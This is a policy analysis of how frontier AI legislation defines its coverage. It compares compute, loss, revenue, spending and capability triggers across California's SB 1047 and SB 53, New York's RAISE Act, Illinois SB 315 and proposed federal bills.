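Researchers measure the progress of pretraining by a model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models after pretraining, using a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. The multiple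 depends on the method of fitting the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

OpenAI's models became much more capable while their loss barely changed, which is a problem for compute thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

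A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, but this solves only part of the problem. If post-training accounts for 10 to 20 percent of total compute, including it raises the count by at most a quarter, even though post-training may greatly change the model.

The acceleration in 2026 raises a different problem. Researchers often describe the relationship between loss and compute with a formula like this one:

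loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last. If OpenAI had kept doubling its compute at a steady rate, its loss would have fallen more and more slowly. It must have started increasing compute faster, or got more out of each operation, or both. A compute threshold detects faster growth in compute but misses gains in what each operation achieves.

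The loss figures alone aren't enough to determine how much research and computing power each contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that, once it fixed the problem, it could use both the research it had accumulated and the computing power that had become available in that time. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat.

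*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides better evidence that efficiency gains can be large. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their budget was a ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. But a developer can clearly improve a model by cleaning up its training data, without increasing the number of operations counted toward the threshold.

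If efficiency explains much of the acceleration at OpenAI, a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses models it would have been meant to catch a year ago. The evidence is still thin. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in two broad indices of capability, so a faster fall in loss has not yet produced an equally sudden rise in what models can do.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a common measure for safety standards. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Developers would agree on limits among themselves, and each would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A legislature could also use loss as the trigger for a law, and unlike compute, loss would reflect improvements in data and training methods.

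In response, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Mowshowitz adds that loss varies with the test data and with how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies. A law based on loss would therefore correct one weakness of compute thresholds but would still not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

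### Distilled models and groups of models

A developer can also build a capable model with less compute by starting from a better one. In distillation, the developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model on the answers. The small model learns from these answers instead of having to extract everything from raw text, so it needs much less compute to reach a given level of capability. Maldonado also mentions quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes the parameters that contribute least.

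A law can deal with quantization and pruning fairly easily by treating the result as a version of the original model. Distillation is harder because the small model is a new one. The law could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, but it would have to specify how much of the small model's training data must come from the large model before this applies. A few thousand of the large model's answers mixed into trillions of words probably shouldn't count.

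Arnold and Bernardo suggest that how the law treats distilled models should depend on the duty it imposes. If the law only requires paperwork, one report can cover a whole group of similar models. If it is meant to prevent a particular harm, it may need to cover distilled versions too, or people could get the same dangerous ability from a model outside the law. A company-based trigger still covers a large company that distils its own model, but it may not help when a small firm distils someone else's.

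Groups of models create a similar gap. A product might use one model to plan, another to write code and a third to check the results. If each took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, the three together took 1.2 × 10^26, but none exceeds the threshold. Adding the totals would work only if the law defined which models belong together, and a product can include models from several companies. Caputo sees the same weakness in the AI Act, whose rules refer to "models" when systems and agents may be becoming the more important source of risk. He says the drafters of the Act's code of practice were trying to fill this gap.

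### Triggers based on capability

All these problems arise because compute measures what a developer puts into a model. A legislature could instead base the trigger on what the model can do, whether its abilities came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation.

A law can define such a trigger by naming particular tests and scores, or by describing the abilities in general terms and letting someone else decide which models have them. The main definition in President Biden's executive order was general. It referred to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can determine whether a model meets this definition with the certainty of a compute count. The order instead used a threshold of 10^26 operations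 to decide which companies had to report.

Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues for a definition that changes as models improve. She says that covering too many models works like a tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and weakens the distinction between frontier models and the many other capable ones. The EU already has some of the flexibility she wants. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that the model lacks these capabilities, and the European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

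Her plan for Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation define "frontier model" has a legal advantage, because the agency's authority would be explicit. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that redefined the term without clear authority would now find it harder to defend its definition in court.

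But Maldonado wants the definition both to follow the most advanced models and to identify abilities that could lead to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and these aims can conflict. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon might be at the frontier in 2026 and well behind it by 2029. A definition that follows the frontier would then drop the model, even though it could still help make the weapon. A definition based on the ability would keep it and add every later model with the same ability, so the category would grow much as it does under a compute threshold. Congress would have to tell the agency which aim comes first.

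A model's properties are also hard to measure, partly because of reasoning models. If performance depends on inference compute, a model may fail a test when it has a minute to work and pass when it has a day. The law would have to specify how much inference compute the tester must allow and which tools the model may use. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to be hardest to assess.

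A law that applies only when tests find dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. If two developers have equally dangerous models, the one that spends months looking for dangerous abilities and finds one has to comply, while the one that runs a few easy tests and finds nothing remains exempt. A developer could get the same result less openly by giving the model too little time on each test. The California working group saw a related problem in an earlier AI policy in New York. It warned that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, the rule may fail because hardly any of them act on it.

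A legislature can reduce this incentive by covering models that a developer should reasonably expect to have a certain ability, so that ignorance would be no excuse. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 used this kind of wording for general performance. A government body or independent auditor could also run the tests, but the law would still have to specify whose models they examine.

The more complete solution is to use a simple threshold as a first filter, which Heim and Koessler, the California working group, and Arnold and Bernardo all favour. Any developer above the threshold would have to test its models, so it could not escape the duty by choosing not to test. These writers would use compute as the filter, but research spending could also work. A spending filter would require a large developer to test everything it builds, including the small reasoning models and distilled models that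 a compute filter would miss.

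## How California moved from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 combined it with the cost of training the model, while SB 53 combines it with the company's revenue.

### SB 1047's compute and cost conditions

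AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's final text, which imposed duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers would estimate the cost themselves, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The July 3, 2024 version, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised, already included the cost condition.

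To see how the two conditions interact, suppose a dollar buys r operations when training begins. The bill then covered a model only if its training compute exceeded the larger of two numbers:

threshold = max(10^26, 100 million × r)

SB 1047's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, are equal when a dollar buys 10^18 operations, which an A100 chip running at full speed performs in about 53 minutes. If prices fell to a quarter of that level, $100 million would buy 4 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. The cost condition therefore raised the compute threshold automatically as computing became cheaper.

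SB 1047 also limited a regulator's power to change which models it covered. From January 1, 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Inside Global Tech noted that the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have been adjusted for inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, models that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch would have stayed exempt.

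The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning an existing covered model. The result counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and the company that did it became a developer with duties of its own. This mattered most for open-weight models. The rule had only the compute condition when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in 2024. At 10^18 operations per dollar, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference until prices fell by two-thirds.

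Most of SB 1047's duties also concerned the model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. A few duties concerned the company, which had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and hire an independent auditor every year.

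### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he disagreed with how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

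Newsom objected that the bill was both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. A trigger based on capabilities could bring in the small, dangerous models, and one based on use could leave out the basic functions. The following summer, California nevertheless added a test of company size, which addresses neither problem. Such a test exempts a small developer however dangerous its model is, and it doesn't distinguish among the ways people use a large company's model.

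### The July 2025 drafts of SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and legislators amended it seven times before it passed, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). They worked out the bill's trigger in the four versions printed between July 8 and September 5.

The July 8 draft applied to "large developers", which it defined by compute alone, as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the draft had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. The draft might not have needed one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July 16 hearing, the legislature's draft findings stated that the compute threshold captured only "highly resourced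 developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

Once a developer passed the threshold, the draft required it to publish a safety protocol for its foundation models in general, not only its largest. The developer could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it chose them. A developer with one model at 2 × 10^26 operations and another at 5 × 10^25 therefore had to account for both. This resembled Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid, in which one large model triggers duties about the developer's wider conduct.

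The draft also allowed the Attorney General to rewrite the definition of a large developer by January 2027 and annually after that. The new definition could use capabilities or money instead of compute, but had to apply to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General decided that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might also create substantial catastrophic risk, only the legislature could extend the law to them.

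At the July hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's condition that a large developer must also have had gross revenue of more than $100 million in the previous calendar year. The condition was meant to spare smaller start-ups, according to the committee's analysis, which took the figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The analysis also cited the California working group's advice that compute works best as a first filter.

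That advice gives the revenue test little support. The working group wanted closer scrutiny of the developers that passed the filter, and it had warned against generic thresholds based on company size. One of its two reasons was that such thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries. That matters less when a law also sets a compute threshold, because those companies won't normally have trained a model with 10^26 operations. The other reason, that small companies can build risky models, still applies.

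### Who asked for the September changes

The revenue threshold had reached $500 million by September 2, according to an Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Three days later, further amendments rewrote the definitions and created two tiers of developer. The privacy committee then held another hearing. Its new analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes since July and attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns".

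The committee does not name anyone who asked for the increase from $100 million to $500 million. The main trade groups on record (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) argued instead in a joint letter that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size".

The origin of the other two changes is clearer. In July, a coalition led by the Chamber had complained that the draft never defined a "frontier" model and so treated foundation models in general as frontier models. The September 5 version added a definition and limited most of the duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The coalition got a narrower bill, although it had wanted the cutoff to depend on a model's risk instead of its compute.

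The same coalition had objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who the law would cover. The September amendments removed this power. The Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions each year, and only the legislature can make them.

The governor's office was also involved in the final amendments. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he worked on them with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the amendments came out of negotiations that included the administration. He said the results included new transparency requirements for small developers.

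Those requirements made the bill broader in one respect, by covering developers with less revenue. Under the July amendments, a developer with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had no obligations. Under the September 5 version, it would have had to publish basic information about new models, report serious incidents and respect the rights of whistleblowers.

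Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether bad actors with less than $500 million in revenue would escape attention. Wiener replied that he didn't want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that smaller developers would still have some duties. In its letter of support, Anthropic added that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is a reasonable argument for a company test alone, but it is weak for SB 53, where the revenue test applies only to developers that have already trained such a model or started to. The argument about the burden on small companies is better, though a company that can pay for 10^26 operations is not a typical start-up.

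The trade groups argued in their letter that the revenue test was a mistake, citing DeepSeek as an example. But Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the compute threshold. Removing the revenue test would not have brought those models under the law. To cover them, California would have needed a lower compute threshold or a test of capabilities.

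### The enacted definitions

SB 53 passed in mid-September by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Its trigger depends on four definitions, which appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

- A **foundation model** is an AI model with three features: training on a broad data set, a design meant for "generality of output", and the ability to adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
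- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes.
- A **frontier developer** is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". This person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold.
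- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if the run will last for months. The definition puts no time limit on the words "has trained", so a company that trained one such model in 2025 and only small ones since is still a frontier developer. It moves in or out of the "large" category as its revenue changes.

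SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. Under SB 1047, the company would have become a developer if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The natural reading of SB 53 is that it wouldn't become one, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intends to use. The trade groups still wanted the bill to make clear that the original developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified.

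### Which developers owe which duties

The table divides the duties in the enacted text. A large frontier developer owes everything in both columns.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Only large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it at least once a year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
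| Transparency report, due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Give a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
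| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| False or misleading statements | Make none that are material about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Make none that are material about following the framework |
| Redactions in published documents | Describe and justify them as far as security and secrecy allow; keep the full text for five years | No further duty |
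| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees for protected reports; tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors |
| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation, in a lawsuit that only the Attorney General can bring |

The penalties widen the gap that the duties create between larger and smaller developers. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine for this, so the state would have to find a remedy in another law. By contrast, a covered employee who blows the whistle can sue over retaliation whatever the company's revenue, and a judge can award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

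SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, although Singer and Phillips-Robins describe this as a duty of large frontier developers. Only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

SB 53 also sets lower maximum fines than SB 1047 would have. According to the Assembly committee, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, regardless of what the model cost or how much the company earns.

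### How far SB 53 is entity-based

SB 53's trigger is still mainly model-based. A company's revenue cannot bring it under the law, and only determines which of the developers already covered because of a model count as large. Smaller developers are partially exempt, and this makes a large difference to them because, as Latham & Watkins observe, most of the obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

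Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a company trigger because they thought much of the risk comes from how a developer runs its systems and its business. California's committee added a revenue test so that start-ups would have less paperwork. A legislator can accept the committee's reason and still believe all the risk comes from the model.

SB 53's duties are closer to the entity-based approach. A large developer's framework must cover internal governance, cybersecurity, incident response and the risks of using its own models. It must also describe how the company reviews its safety assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. These rules govern how an organisation makes decisions, and a company could break them without changing its models.

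Even so, the framework has to cover only the company's *frontier* models. The transparency report is tied to the release of a model, an arrangement Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid. SB 53 largely lets the developer decide when it has changed a model enough to require a new report, and the framework must describe how the developer decides. Only the summaries of internal-use risks are due on a regular schedule, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended for reporting in general.

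The whistleblower rules cover more of the company than the act's other rules do. According to AGORA's copy of the act, their definition of catastrophic risk includes foundation models, not just frontier models. An employee responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the developer's smaller models. Wiener mentioned this exception at the September hearing. But compute still determines which employers must follow the rules.

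SB 53 was closest to entity-based regulation in mid-July. The bill then applied only to developers with both a large model and substantial revenue, and it required a developer's safety protocol to cover its foundation models in general. The September amendments raised the revenue threshold but removed smaller models from the protocol. Under the enacted law, company size helps determine which developers have the heaviest duties, but most of those duties apply to a narrower set of models than in July.

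### A $10 billion company below the compute threshold

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would not be a frontier developer under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. It therefore couldn't be a large frontier developer, even though its revenue would be twenty times the threshold for that category. It wouldn't have to publish a framework or a transparency report, or report a critical safety incident. The act's whistleblower rules wouldn't apply either, although California's general whistleblower law would.

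SB 1047 would have exempted the company too, no matter how much it had spent on the model. Under the EU's AI Act, the model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk because its training compute is nine times the European threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would cover the company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which can't be determined from its revenue alone.

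Suppose the company spends another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for the same model. The total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, and the company takes on every duty in the table. The extra training may have changed the model a great deal or hardly at all, but the company's security, management and staff are the same as before.

If the company instead leaves that model alone and starts training a new one that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer as soon as training begins. However, its framework never has to cover the older model. Under the July amendments, the company would have had to include the older model in its safety protocol or explain why leaving it out was safe.

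## The triggers in New York, Illinois and the federal bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The act applied to frontier AI developers that had spent more than a set amount on compute. Nine months later, New York replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Illinois adopted the same threshold in 2026, and members of Congress have proposed tests based on both revenue and spending.

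### The RAISE Act's spending test

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), covered two kinds of frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, the same two conditions as in SB 1047. The other was a model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million worth of compute.

Only "large developers" had duties. These were people or companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

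The $100 million total made no difference for most developers, because a single ordinary frontier model already cost more than that to train. It mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

Suppose two companies each spend $8 million distilling the same frontier model, with equally capable results. One of them had trained the original for $150 million, so it is a large developer and must write a safety protocol for the small model too. The other has no duties, and would have to distil 13 models at that price before its total spending passed $100 million. Whether the law covered a distilled model therefore depended on what else the company had spent, and to that extent New York was already using a company-level test.

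The distillation rule covered models trained with far less compute than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, the rule's $5 million threshold equals 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the usual one. The rule therefore covered some distilled models that a compute threshold would miss, but mainly those from companies that had also trained a large model.

The test was much narrower than the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, which counts all of a company's spending on advanced AI research in a year. The RAISE Act counted only the final training run of each model that already qualified as a frontier model, priced at average market rates for cloud computing. A company that spent $90 million on each of 20 undistilled models would have spent $1.8 billion on training, yet its total under the act would have been zero. But the total had no time limit, so a developer that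 passed $100 million stayed above it even if it never trained another large model.

A company could also become a large developer by buying all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model, regardless of how much it had spent on training. The duties then passed from the original developer to the buyer. Universities were exempt for their academic research.

Large developers had heavier duties than SB 53 later imposed. They had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

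### New York adopts California's threshold

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. In New York, a governor can sign a bill as passed in return for a second bill containing the agreed amendments. The state therefore had a law with a spending test for three months, although a revenue test was expected to replace it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published two weeks after the signing, based its advice to developers on the revenue test.

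Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection concerns the duties and is fair for a rule such as the ban on "unreasonable" risk, but it is no reason to reject measuring a developer's spending, which the bill had defined quite precisely.

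According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, negotiated a compromise that used California's wording for much of the law but kept several provisions that New York's legislators had approved.

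Legislators introduced the amendment to New York's RAISE Act on January 6, 2026, and finished passing it on March 11, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Hochul signed it on March 27, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended law uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It drops the $100 million and $5 million cost tests and the rule on distillation.

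Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers. That is true of well-funded companies with few customers. A start-up that spent $400 million training a model but earned $20 million in revenue was a large developer under the first version and isn't one now.

The amendment made the law broader for other companies. Every frontier developer now has some duties, whereas previously only large developers did. The first version would not have covered a rich company that trains a model with 10^26 operations for $70 million, but that company now counts as a large frontier developer. Falling computing prices make such cases more likely.

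Distilled models lost the most coverage under the new definition. A large developer can use 10^25 operations to distill its best model into a smaller one, and the smaller model does not count as a frontier model. Under the first definition, it would have counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The amended law still differs from California's in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write rules and enforce the law. Davis Polk observes that only large frontier developers face civil enforcement, as in California. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million.

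The new trigger fits the legislature's stated purpose poorly. The legislature says in the findings of the amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A company's revenue is a weak indicator of those risks once the company has trained a frontier model.

### Illinois adds yearly audits

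Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, lists several provisions that match New York's, including the 72-hour deadline, the ownership filings and the $3 million maximum for repeat violations. Like California, Illinois requires developers to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

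The main addition is that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Revenue is a more sensible test for this duty than for most of the others, because an audit costs money whether or not the model is dangerous, and revenue is some evidence that a company can pay for one. The test still produces odd results near the threshold. A developer with $510 million in revenue must hire an auditor even if its model is less capable than that of an exempt developer with $490 million.

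Illinois does not license the auditors. Virginia considered a licensing system in 2026, but legislators only ordered a study of it. The federal proposals would go further.

### The $50 million floor in the June draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad AI bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its frontier provisions largely follow the state laws, but it adds a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer. A company meets the definition only if it has a model above 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million, as in the state laws.

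The federal draft's revenue floor is lower than the threshold in California's July 2025 amendments, but it creates the same gap by exempting developers below it from all duties. A company with $30 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations has to publish basic reports and disclose safety incidents under SB 53, but would have no such duties under the federal draft.

For three years after enactment, the draft would also override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. A small frontier developer might then have no reporting duties under either state or federal law.

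The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June draft covered a narrower subject and a shorter period, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

For companies above $500 million, the draft was stricter than any of the state laws. These companies would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would check every six months whether the company complied with the act and had adequate precautions against catastrophic risk.

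### The FRONTIER Act's two higher tiers

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican.

The sponsors had changed the trigger considerably. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no revenue floor, so any company that trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Above that level are two tiers, and a company must pass two tests to enter each one:

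- A **large frontier developer** has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

The bill includes affiliates' money. It also totals the figures over the previous 36 months, so its thresholds are lower than they look beside California's annual one. A company reaches the large tier if it averages about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in development spending. For the very large tier, the averages are about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

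In the large tier, the development spending test is harder to meet than the revenue test, because few companies can spend $1 billion on AI in three years without earning $50 million in revenue. The revenue test mainly exempts research companies that have investors but hardly any customers, and these may be working on very capable models. Revenue could exclude more companies from the very large tier. For example, a developer that spent $12 billion and earned $3 billion over the period would stay in the large tier.

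Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The transparency report must include risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework, but developers in the lowest tier don't have to write a framework, so they may have nothing to include.

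Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow such a framework, and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they are following it. They must also send the department a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have registered by filing a current statement of their ownership and paying a fee. Registration is lighter than a licence because the department doesn't approve the company's work.

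Very large frontier developers must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously and report at least every six months. An ordinary auditor under the bill checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, while the licensed organisation must judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but should fail the assessment.

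The June draft required both kinds of review for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with $600 million a year in revenue and $2 billion in development spending over three years would need only the audit.

The FRONTIER Act would subject small developers to stronger enforcement than California does. Under SB 53, California can fine only large frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its transparency and reporting rules, whatever the developer's size. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending work on a model at any frontier developer.

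### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would displace

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act has no end date, but it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments of how developers manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI and enforce general laws.

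The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws that states have already passed, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is meant to target. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't fall naturally under any of the three subjects, so they would probably survive. The bill has no such protections, although the June draft had them.

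The restriction on states covers more developers than the federal duties do. It applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including models trained on well under 10^26 operations. If a company had a dangerous model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, a state could not require safety disclosures from it, and neither would the federal law. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules, but only within the limits Congress set.

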